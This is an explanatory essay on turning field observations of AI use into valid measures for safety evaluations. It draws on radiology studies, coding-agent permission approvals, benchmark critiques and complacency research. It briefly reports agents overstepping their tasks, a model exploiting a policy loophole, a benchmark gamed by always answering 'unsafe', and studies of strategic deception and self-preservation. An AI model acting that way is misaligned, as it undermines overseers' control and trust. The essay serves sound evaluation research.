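# Turning field observations into measurable constructs for safety evaluations

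## Field observations, constructs and safety evaluations

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) in workplaces mostly report their findings in words. They watch people use an AI system, interview them, read incident reports, or go through software logs. They might then report that staff have stopped checking the output or have found a way round an approval step. Safety evaluators repeat the same tasks under the same conditions with an AI system, or with a person using one, and report how often a given thing happened. Both groups often worry about the same problems, and an evaluator may well want a test for something a field researcher has seen. Most of the difficulty in building such a test is in deciding what to count.

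Much of the discussion concerns three patterns. Overreliance means relying on an AI system where one should not, as when a driver follows a navigation app down a road that a sign in plain view marks as closed. A workaround is an informal way of reaching a goal that people use because something blocks or slows the prescribed procedure. For example, a clerk might use a colleague's login because unlocking their own account takes an hour. Diffusion of responsibility means that each party becomes less ready to act or check because others could do so, as when two managers sign the same invoice, each assuming the other has read it. Researchers have more exact definitions of all three, some of them competing. They also distinguish reliance, which is acting on an AI system's output, from trust, which is an attitude, so a person can rely on a tool they distrust.

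### Records from the field

A field observation is a record of what people or AI systems do in their ordinary setting. Such a record can be very detailed without showing how often anything happens. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight final-year master's students in Paris for seven months, all with internships, consulting projects or research jobs. They collected 30 hours of recorded meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 pages of participants' notes and more than 600 conversations with chatbots. From this they drew four concepts about the labour of making a general-purpose chatbot usable for a particular job. For instance, workers have to break their activity into pieces that the system can process. The meetings were held away from the workplace because many workers hide or play down their use of AI where employers discourage it or colleagues think it lazy. Workers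 would presumably do the same in a survey at the office.

Interviews can reveal reasons that an observer cannot see. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), thirteen interns and junior software developers described how they decide when to use AI. Their main criterion was whether they could check the result, which mattered more than deadlines or complexity. Laboratory tests of overreliance often give participants both the problem and the AI's answer, so participants don't get to decide whether to use AI based on whether they could check its output. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, much of the effort comes after the AI has finished, when workers verify the draft and fix whatever does not fit the local context before a client sees it. An evaluator who scored only the draft would miss that work.

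Logs provide counts, but only of events that the software registers. Incident reports describe failures and seldom the uneventful uses in between. They therefore cannot yield a failure rate on their own, but they are still a good source of test material. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including those that users report.

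### Scores from an evaluation

Evaluators fix in advance most of what a field researcher leaves open. In Anthropic's terminology, a task has defined inputs and success criteria, each attempt at it is a trial, and the logic that scores the attempt is a grader. The transcript is the full record of what the system wrote and did, while the outcome is the final state of the environment. An AI agent that books flights may write that it has booked a seat, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agentic evaluation is a test of this kind, in which an AI system takes many steps with tools in an environment and graders score its actions.

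AI agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat the trials, and the reported score depends on how they combine the results. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The score also depends on what the grader can recognise. In one flight-booking task, the grader recorded a failure because Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did. A person watching might have called this good service, or a workaround.

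A grader cannot score a field researcher's remark that "they rely on it too much", because no single observable event corresponds to it. Overreliance is a construct, an abstract property that researchers can measure only through its observable signs. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that people also disagree about what such concepts mean, and they borrow a four-level framework from the social sciences to separate arguments about meaning from arguments about method. An indicator is an observable variable that serves as a sign of the construct. For overreliance, one candidate is the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts. Operationalization means building the procedure that produces the measurements, which includes choosing the cases, deciding what counts as accepting an answer, and writing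 the rule for adding up the results. Construct validity is how well the resulting measure reflects the construct its designers had in mind.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating the grading pushes evaluators towards constructs that a machine can score easily, and so towards proxies for what they care about. An acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs that people go along with, is very easy to score.

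### Radiologists at one hospital

A field study of radiologists suggests what such a rate would detect. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large US teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, some with AI and some without, and held 33 interviews. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. Each had its own AI tool. In all three, the radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI result. The two differed in most cases, and none of the tools explained its result.

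The chest radiologists investigated the area that the tool had marked by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and going back to older scans. Dr. T found three unexpected marks; he overruled one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr. F examined two unexpected marks and recognised both as normal bone. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, telephoned, and worked on another case while she waited, before reluctantly writing her report without it.

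The breast radiologists each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, at under three minutes a case. They glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them, which one radiologist described as "blowing it off". In the bone-age department, the tool wrote its estimate into the report before the radiologist opened the case. The estimate roughly matched the radiologist's own in about a third of cases. When it didn't, the radiologists tended to look again at the same X-ray and textbook pictures, and rarely changed their minds.

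### What an acceptance rate keeps and loses

A simple usage count would have shown no difference between the departments, because everyone looked at the AI results. An acceptance rate would probably have separated the chest department from the other two. It would also have measured how often chest radiologists updated their opinions. Lebovitz and colleagues write only that they did so "regularly", which could mean one case in five or four in five. With a rate, one could also compare Urbanside with another hospital, or with itself a year later.

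Dr. F, who studied two marks and rejected both, has the same acceptance rate as a breast radiologist who dismisses two marks after a glance: zero out of two. The rate therefore misses the difference between reflective and unreflective rejection, which is the study's main finding. It also cannot distinguish a radiologist who checks a mark and agrees from one who just agrees. Some of the agreement it counts is not due to the AI at all. In the third of bone-age cases where the radiologists' view matched the AI's estimate, they had made up their minds before they saw it. Someone would also have to decide whether "8 years" accepts "8 years 4 months", because the tool reported years and months while the radiologists worked in whole years.

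An acceptance rate also omits the reasons for doctors' decisions. Time pressure was severe in the breast department, and Dr. E, in the chest department, explained her caution by saying that "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". Her remark is directly relevant to diffusion of responsibility because it suggests that the tool had not weakened her own sense of responsibility.

The researchers had no long-term outcomes for the patients, so we can't tell from the rate or the field notes who was right. Some of the dismissals may have been mistakes and others good judgment. This limits what we can conclude from Urbanside about overreliance. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the breast and bone-age radiologists as blindly accepting or blindly ignoring the AI, but most of the cases they recount from those departments are of ignoring it. If anything, that points towards too little reliance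 rather than overreliance.

A real acceptance rate, measured on a much larger scale, has the same limits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records of 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from a US hospital system, before and after it introduced an AI tool for spotting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists' final reports agreed with the tool 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year, but only 12% by the second. The researchers say this drop could reflect learning or automation bias, in which radiologists gradually come to defer to the tool. A safety evaluator would welcome learning but worry about automation bias, and can't tell which occurred from the rejection rate alone.

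The logs also recorded whether a radiologist had moved the cursor over the AI's alert. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts and those who hovered over about 45% both agreed with the flags roughly 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the tool while the second vetted it. This reading is plausible and close to the contrast at Urbanside, but hovering is only an indicator of attention, since a radiologist can read an alert without touching the mouse.

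### Tests of people, of AI systems, and of both

Evaluators who want to go beyond such records have to choose whose behaviour to test. In a test of people using AI, the researchers control what the AI shows and measure what the person does with it. They may put a deliberate mistake, called a seeded error, in the AI's output to see whether the person catches it. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can tell whether the person was right to accept the output, which the hospital records could not show.

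A test of an AI system alone involves no live user. In one simple form, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls model testing, evaluators give an application a fixed set of prompts. Agentic evaluations usually test the system alone too, even when a second language model plays the user. Such tests can show whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut, but they are a poor way to find overreliance by people. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists overreliance among the risks that are hard to elicit naturally with benchmark tasks.

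In a joint test, a real person works with a live AI system and evaluators score the combined result. One example is the human uplift study, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) defines as a study where people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI assistance. The word "uplift" causes some confusion because safety researchers often use it to mean a gain in the ability to do harm, while others use it for any gain in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore reserves a separate name for trials that assign people to conditions at random and assume no direction of effect. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), safety evaluators still rarely measure how much AI adds to people's harmful capabilities beyond conventional tools.

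Results from one kind of test may not carry over to another. In its pilot, NIST put the same applications through model testing and through field testing, where people used them for realistic purposes. Based on annotators' answers, a meal-planning application had a risk score of 6.30 out of 10 in model testing and 3.56 in field testing. A travel planner showed the reverse pattern, with 0.72 in model testing and 3.06 in field testing. The comparison is rough because the field score drew on some extra questions. The prompts probably matter too. One of the fixed meal prompts used in model testing asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", whereas field testers planned their own meals.

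Ecological validity, as the term is now used, is the degree to which a finding from a study setting holds in the setting of interest. Radiology again shows how hard this can be to judge. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz ran an experiment in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the AI's signals too little weight, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' report of the experiment. In the hospital system, rejections of the AI's flags fell by more than half within two years. Both findings may be correct, since the images and tasks differed and the hospital's radiologists had years to get used to their tool. An evaluator who had only the experimental results would have had little reason to expect the drop in rejections.

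## From field notes to a defined construct

Political scientists had to turn contested words into scores long before AI evaluators did. Suppose someone gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when one party still dominated its politics. Adcock and Collier (2001) argue in *Measurement Validity* that we can't clearly say whether such a score is fair until we know which meaning of "democratic" it is meant to reflect. One critic may accept the scorer's definition but think it was applied badly to Mexico. Another may think the definition leaves out something essential. Better data about Mexico could settle the first disagreement but not the second. A field note such as "they don't really check the AI" is open to both kinds of disagreement.

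### The four levels

Wallach and colleagues adapted Adcock and Collier's four-level framework for generative AI. The first level, the background concept, is everything people mean by a word, including conflicting meanings. Systematization narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition of which observable events count and how they combine into an amount. Operationalization turns the definition into measurement instruments, such as a scoring rule, annotator guidelines or a trained classifier. Researchers then apply the instruments to data to get the fourth level, the measurements. Wallach and colleagues add a process called interrogation, in which researchers ask whether the instruments and measurements are valid.

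Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A team might start by choosing the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then draw on linguistics and psychology for a list of patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text in an output as the number of times these patterns occur. The team can do all of this before writing code or hiring annotators. People who can't audit a classifier can still read the list and object, for instance, that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

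Researchers also move back up the levels. Some scholars noticed that several Central and South American countries scored well on election-based definitions of democracy even though the military had sole control over whole areas of policy. They added the condition that the elected government must have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a friendly amendment because it serves the idea behind the original definition. Field researchers are well placed to supply such amendments because they see the cases that a definition misclassifies.

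The two papers differ on how much validity should cover. Adcock and Collier confine it to the levels from the systematized concept down, and treat arguments about the background concept as important but separate. They point out that anyone who judges a measure against a word with several meanings may reach a different verdict for each meaning. Wallach and colleagues apply the same checks to the definition as to the instruments. This wider use seems preferable for safety evaluations, because a team can measure a badly defined concept very accurately. The team still needs to work out whether a problem lies in the definition or the instruments.

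### Skipping the definition

Wallach and colleagues wrote in a 2024 version of their argument that machine-learning researchers "appear to jump straight from background concepts to measurement instruments". They point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype people. Both start from a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to apply it. The workers have to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and they may well decide differently from one another. If they do, the resulting score mixes several people's definitions.

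Often the step is incomplete rather than missing. Descriptions of mathematics benchmarks, for example, usually indicate whether the score reflects final answers or reasoning steps. But small choices can still change what a result means. Someone measuring how much of its training data a model regurgitates must decide whether a match requires 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) or 50, and whether a translation counts.

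*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) quote two of its figures in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*: 21.7% of the benchmarks came with no definition of the phenomenon they claimed to measure, and only 16.0% came with any statistical test of the benchmark's own properties. Nearly four in five did have some definition, so the weaker criticism that many definitions don't specify which events count is more convincing. The 21.7% figure doesn't show how many have this problem.

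ImpactBench is an attempt to supply the missing level. It has 809 metrics of AI behaviour, derived from experts' constructs and existing benchmarks. For learning, guiding a student towards their own solution counts as beneficial, while doing the task for them without any instruction counts as harmful. Most human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This is evidence about how well the instrument applies its definitions. A teacher who believes that a finished solution can help a beginner would be disputing the definition itself, and even perfect agreement with the judge would not settle that dispute.

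### Coding, negative cases and neighbours

Qualitative researchers already have methods for much of this work. They start by coding, which means attaching short labels to passages in notes or transcripts and then comparing and merging the labels. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) coded interviews with 18 software practitioners about permission requests, the prompts in which an AI agent requests approval to run a command, change a file or use an outside resource. Two researchers coded two transcripts together to align their labels, and a third later recoded two transcripts as a check. Few new labels appeared after the twelfth interview and none in the last two, so the team stopped recruiting.

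Coding the interviews split the remark "people don't read the prompts" into several behaviours. Some interviewees skimmed the prompts and some approved them by default. Others gave blanket permission, which stopped the prompts from appearing. An evaluator who had only the original remark would probably have built a test for one of these behaviours and missed the rest.

The next step is to look for negative cases, which match the wording of a definition but not the idea behind it, or the reverse. Adcock and Collier describe a similar process, in which researchers adjust the definition and the sorting of cases until they fit each other. One proposed sign that a democracy is firmly established is that it has survived severe crises. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell objected that this standard would rank some Latin American democracies as more firmly established than those of southern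 Europe, which he thought absurd.

With permission prompts, a negative case might be an engineer who approves everything at once but watches the agent work and stops it when it goes wrong. Many people may work this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often and interrupted the agent more often.

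A definition must also distinguish the concept from related ones. The sociologist Kenneth Bollen argued that voter turnout is a sign of political participation rather than of democracy, and found that it correlated only weakly with proposed indicators of democracy. Unread approval must likewise be distinguished from trust, fatigue and a deliberate decision to delegate. It also differs from overreliance, which also depends on whether the request deserved approval.

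The next step is to choose the indicators and the rule for combining them, which can greatly change the result. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approve each of seven types of agent action without close review. 21% said they often did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools, the highest figure for any single type. But the same answers show that 64% often did so for at least one type. "At least one" is a sensible rule if a single lapse can do serious damage, but it will also make almost any group look careless if the list of actions is long enough.

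### Building an instrument from interviews

In an exploratory sequential design, researchers do interviews or observation first and build an instrument from what they find. *Using an exploratory sequential mixed methods design* describes how a team adapted a questionnaire about illness for African Americans with diabetes. It identifies two points where the qualitative and quantitative work are combined: "building", where the team writes questionnaire items from the qualitative data, and "merging", where it compares the two sets of findings to see whether they agree. The interviews can also have a smaller role, as in *Generative AI Engagement and Perceived Nutrition-Oriented Feeding Practices Among Urban Indonesian Mothers*, where the researchers took five dimensions from the literature and used the qualitative phase to refine them.

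Salerno and colleagues used a design of this kind, turning their final codes into answer options for a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom went on to the questions about permissions. The team left out findings that were very specific, overlapped with others or were hard to operationalise. After a trial run, they also dropped a question about unexpected agent behaviour because the fixed answers felt too restrictive, though a safety evaluator might have found that topic the most interesting part of the interviews.

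In the interview phase, almost half of the participants said they understood the agent's behaviour only partly or not at all, whereas 73% of respondents in the survey phase believed they understood it fully. The two samples differ, so the gap may reflect a real difference in understanding. We would also expect such a gap if people admit more in a conversation than on a form.

### Forty approvals

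Suppose a field researcher sits beside an engineer using a coding agent and writes, "She approves the agent's requests without reading them." The software has logged 40 approvals, recording how long each request was and how many seconds passed between its appearance and her click. At 240 words a minute, a 30-word request takes 7.5 seconds to read, so a click after two seconds is too fast. By this rule, the engineer approved 30 of the 40 requests faster than she could have read them.

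The naive rate is 30/40, or 75%. A researcher who reports it is claiming that three-quarters of the engineer's approvals came too fast for her to have read the request. This would interest whoever designs the prompts, since most of them seem to go unread. But 22 of the 30 fast approvals were for harmless read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder. The other 18 approvals in the log were consequential, because the agent was asking to change, delete or send something.

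| Type of request approved | Too fast to read | Slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, read-only | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Consequential | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The researcher presumably wasn't worried about folder listings, so a systematized version of the note might define an unread consequential approval as permission for an action that could change or expose something of value, given in less time than it takes to read the request. The rate then becomes 8/18, meaning that 44% of the approvals that could have done harm came too fast for the engineer to have read the request. This doesn't show that the eight approvals were mistakes, since all eight actions may have been fine, or that she read the other ten requests, since she may have been doing something else before approving them.

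The systematized rate also depends less on the agent. If the agent had asked for twice as many folder listings and the engineer had approved them all just as fast, the naive rate would have risen to 52/62, or 84%, while the systematized rate would have stayed at 44%, because she would have treated consequential requests the same as before.

This estimate is much less precise, however. With only 18 approvals, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 66%, and even that assumes that one person's clicks are independent of each other. As Wallach and colleagues point out, researchers also have to say which population their data represent. These approvals may not represent unobserved work, because an engineer may read more than usual when someone is watching.

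The engineer was fast on all 22 harmless requests but on fewer than half of the consequential ones. She almost certainly saw something of the requests before slowing down for the right ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Spotting the word "delete" takes far less than 7.5 seconds. The reading-time rule may therefore be too strict, and some of the eight fast approvals may have followed an adequate glance.

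### Seven lenses on the approval measure

Measures of a construct like this one cannot be checked against known correct answers, so Wallach and colleagues recommend seven lenses, each of which gives a different kind of evidence about whether a measure is valid.

Face validity is whether the definition and the measure look reasonable to people who know the subject. It is subjective, and Adcock and Collier avoid the term because they found so many definitions of it. But it is easy to check. Engineers might point out that the agent explains its plan before the prompt appears, so they have already read about the action when timing starts. That would count against the measure, and it would be better to learn it before collecting another thousand approvals.

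A measure has content validity if it covers what it should and nothing else. Wallach and colleagues divide content validity into three parts, one of which is contestedness, or whether people dispute the concept. Some engineers would deny that approving something without reading it is a lapse when the agent is in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in controlled settings.

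Another part is substantive validity, which fails if the measure omits something important or includes something irrelevant. The 44% figure leaves out engineers who have granted blanket permissions. An engineer who has turned the prompts off reads fewer requests than anyone, but she isn't in the data because she has no approvals to time. The category "read-only" could also cause trouble, because reading a file of passwords changes nothing but can still be disastrous. In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data.

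The remaining part, structural validity, concerns how the indicators combine. In the 44% figure, renaming a file counts as much as deleting a database. This weakness is common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass/fail rates and ignore severity. The approval measure also ignores refusals. If the engineer had read and refused another six consequential requests, she would have approved 8 out of 24 unread, or 33%, but the measure would still be 44% because its denominator includes only approvals.

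To check convergent validity, a researcher compares the measure with other measures of the same thing. She could interrupt the engineer just after an approval and ask what the command will do, or track the engineer's eyes. If the engineer could explain the commands in the eight fast approvals just as well as those in the ten slow ones, that would count against the timing rule. Asking people whether they read the requests is a weaker comparison, because they may overstate how carefully they read. In the survey, 47.7% said they read them carefully. Adcock and Collier warn that two measures may also agree because they share a bias. For example, timing and eye-tracking would both record a request as unread if the engineer already knew what it would be.

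Discriminant validity requires that the measure differ from measures of other things. If an engineer's rate could be predicted from how fast she clicks through calendar invitations, it would be a measure of haste. Care in reviewing code is a more closely related construct. Among the 105 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other 97 who answered, the figure was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance, so an evaluator should not assume that careful code reviewers are careful approvers. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review. These findings are all self-reported, and a log might contradict them.

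A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts related events that are not part of its definition. Engineers with high rates should later have to undo more of the actions they approved than engineers with low rates. If they didn't, that would count against the measure, although damage may be so rare that a small study would find no difference anyway. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually approved the action explicitly. This makes approvals reasonable to study, though approving a bad request after reading it is a different failure from approving it unread.

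To test hypothesis validity, researchers check whether the measure confirms something they already have good reason to believe. Adcock and Collier call a similar procedure AHEM, for "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure". In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The engineer's log fits this, because all ten of her slow approvals were consequential. If she had approved every kind of request equally fast, that would have been evidence against the timing rule.

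However, some plausible hypotheses are unsafe to assume when validating a measure. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who were aware of a security incident or a worrying practice often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. A researcher who assumed that developers who know of incidents take more care could have thrown out a good measure. Researchers also can't use a measure to test a hypothesis they assumed in order to validate it, because the reasoning would be circular.

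Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. If an employer ranked engineers by their rate of unread approvals, the engineers would soon learn to wait eight seconds before clicking. The rate would fall to zero without anyone reading more, and the company could cite it as proof of human oversight. Other engineers might switch the prompts off. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was already complaining that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If the rate fell but engineers could recall no more about the requests than before, that would be a sign that they had changed their behavior to suit the measure.

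### How agentic benchmarks fare

Critics have recently applied similar checks to tests of AI agents, and the tests have done poorly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an assessment of ten popular benchmarks in which seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because doing nothing passes any task whose correct result is an unchanged database.

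Caban also examined 55 papers on agentic evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The papers were chosen partly to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban suggests that losses of validity multiply. If a test kept 70% of the valid signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its grading, it would keep at most 42% overall (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic and could not put a number on the grading stage for any of the benchmarks examined. It is a useful warning that several tolerable weaknesses can together make a bad test, but evaluators can't yet use it to calculate how valid a test is.

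Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the proportion of unsafe records, π. Its score is therefore

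F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Like the engineer who waits eight seconds before every click, a model can score well without doing what the measure is meant to capture.

The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge it had the worst result, recognising only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer can't use one benchmark in place of the other as a general measure of safety. They don't conclude that either is invalid, since the two test different behaviours. AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a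 separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.72), which is convergent evidence that it measures that narrower construct.

Their study also shows how easily such checks can mislead when there are few models. The rank correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge scores was −0.64 with seven models, but 0.02 with 18.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged each study's construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the findings generalise beyond the test). Only one study did well enough to support a strong judgment, which was against the presence of situational awareness, an AI system's ability to know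 and use facts about itself and its circumstances.

The systems in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. External validity was the most widespread problem, and Uuk and colleagues think it may never be high for the most dangerous properties, because researchers can't responsibly create the realistic conditions it would require. They stress that weak evidence for a danger doesn't show that the danger is absent.

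## Complacency and the need for a baseline

Some researchers doubt that every word in a field report names something an evaluator could measure. Their main example is complacency, which accident investigators have long attributed to people who monitor machines. Suppose a pilot misses a warning light and the investigators write that she was complacent. If their only evidence is the missed light, they have restated the failure without explaining it. A field researcher who writes "overreliance" next to an AI mistake that nobody caught can easily do the same.

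### The folk-models dispute

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that has passed into science without becoming more precise. They say that people who use folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large construct into parts they could measure. The *Complacency* entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference, lists seven descriptions that have been equated with complacency in the literature, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). Replacing "complacency" with "self-satisfaction" does not give someone observing an air traffic controller anything easier to measure.

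They also argue that folk models cannot be falsified. For example, if investigators would call a crew complacent both for seldom looking at an instrument and for looking at it but missing the problem, no crew that had an accident could show that it wasn't complacent.

Their remaining premise is that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant for. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, at 75%. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety firm Aerossurance, reports this figure and warns that complacency may have been a convenient label. Even if the investigators applied the label consistently, we would need to know how many uneventful shifts also involved complacency before blaming it for the accidents.

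These premises describe how people commonly use the word, and using it more carefully avoids some of the trouble. In a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, a rail team walked back along a line that was open to trains, as it had done earlier that day without incident. Everyone on the team agreed that complacency played a part. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose proposal Aerossurance describes, would instead ask whether the team failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. The answer matters because training people to spot trains won't help a team that already knows about them. Dekker and Hollnagel themselves propose putting less weight on inferred states of mind and measuring characteristics of performance.

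Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three constructs: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They point to a large body of experiments and argue that researchers can operationalize all three with behavioural, physiological and subjective measures. They also argue that the constructs are distinct from performance, so using them to explain performance isn't circular. If researchers could infer a pilot's workload only from her mistakes, they couldn't use it to explain those mistakes. With a separate measure, they could find that her workload was heavy even when she made no mistakes.

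For those three constructs, this reply answers the charge about falsification well, because a study could falsify the claim that pilots with a higher measured workload miss more alarms. It also partly answers the charge of relabelling, because a construct with its own measures is more than a synonym. It is a weaker answer to the charge of overgeneralization, since an investigator can still write that a dead pilot "lost situation awareness" when nobody measured the pilot's awareness. Complacency isn't one of the three constructs, so a reader could accept everything Parasuraman and colleagues say in their abstract and still think that Dekker and Hollnagel are right about complacency.

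### How often an optimal monitor would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a narrower criticism in 2000 that also offers a way to repair the concept. They argued that complacency means looking too seldom, so showing that a person was complacent requires first stating how often someone monitoring optimally would have looked. A missed signal isn't enough evidence, because someone who divides her attention perfectly between several displays will still sometimes be looking at the wrong one. Aerossurance quotes their warning that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". Moray later distinguished complacent monitoring from "eutectic" monitoring, which is about optimal, and "sceptical" monitoring, which is more frequent than necessary.

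Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) have since defined complacency similarly, as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance", in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. They developed a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards it, but a score can't show that someone monitored a particular system too little. To show that, a researcher needs to know the optimal monitoring rate, which SKYbrary describes as very difficult to define.

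Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in the IFIP conference volume *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, tried to define it for a simple flight simulation. Their 24 participants had three equally important tasks: keeping an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, keeping fuel levels within limits, and watching four engine gauges. Automation normally corrected abnormal gauge readings, and when it failed, the participant had ten seconds to step in. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 87.5% of them for one group, leaving two for the participant, and 56.25% for another, leaving seven. For the remaining participants, it alternated between the two levels. An eye tracker recorded where everyone looked.

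To find the optimum, Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study in which people glanced at one task at a fixed rate, paced by a metronome. They fitted a cost curve to each task, running from 1 if a person never looked to 0 if they looked all the time. They then minimised the total cost

C(x, y, z) = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1.

Here x, y and z are looks per second at the gauges, the aircraft and the fuel. They can't add up to more than one because each look takes one second in the model. With the more reliable automation, the best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

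The participants with consistently reliable automation detected the smallest share of its failures, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of complacency. They also looked at the gauges less than the other groups, and their monitoring was significantly less efficient than the optimum. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, this looks like complacency. But by the eighth of the 12 blocks, they were monitoring about as efficiently as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to grow with long use of reliable automation. That conclusion depends on making growth over time part of the definition. If complacency just means looking too rarely, these participants were complacent early on and less so later.

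Their detection rate stayed below the other groups' even after their looking improved, so a researcher who measured only the detection rate would have missed the improvement.

The optimum depends on how the model penalizes missed failures. The penalty for neglecting the gauges was the share of failures missed, so missing one failure out of two was as bad as missing half of seven, and the optimum was almost the same for both levels of reliability. If every missed failure had carried the same penalty, the optimum would have been to give the less reliable automation more attention. The model also ignores the time people spend looking at the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson treat the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies and don't expect anyone to reach it.

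This choice also affects how we interpret other experiments. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and spread their attention roughly equally among them. If only the share of failures missed matters, this may have been close to optimal. If each missed failure is equally bad, they probably looked too little at the least reliable display or too much at the most reliable one. We can't tell from the eye-tracking data which way of weighing failures is right.

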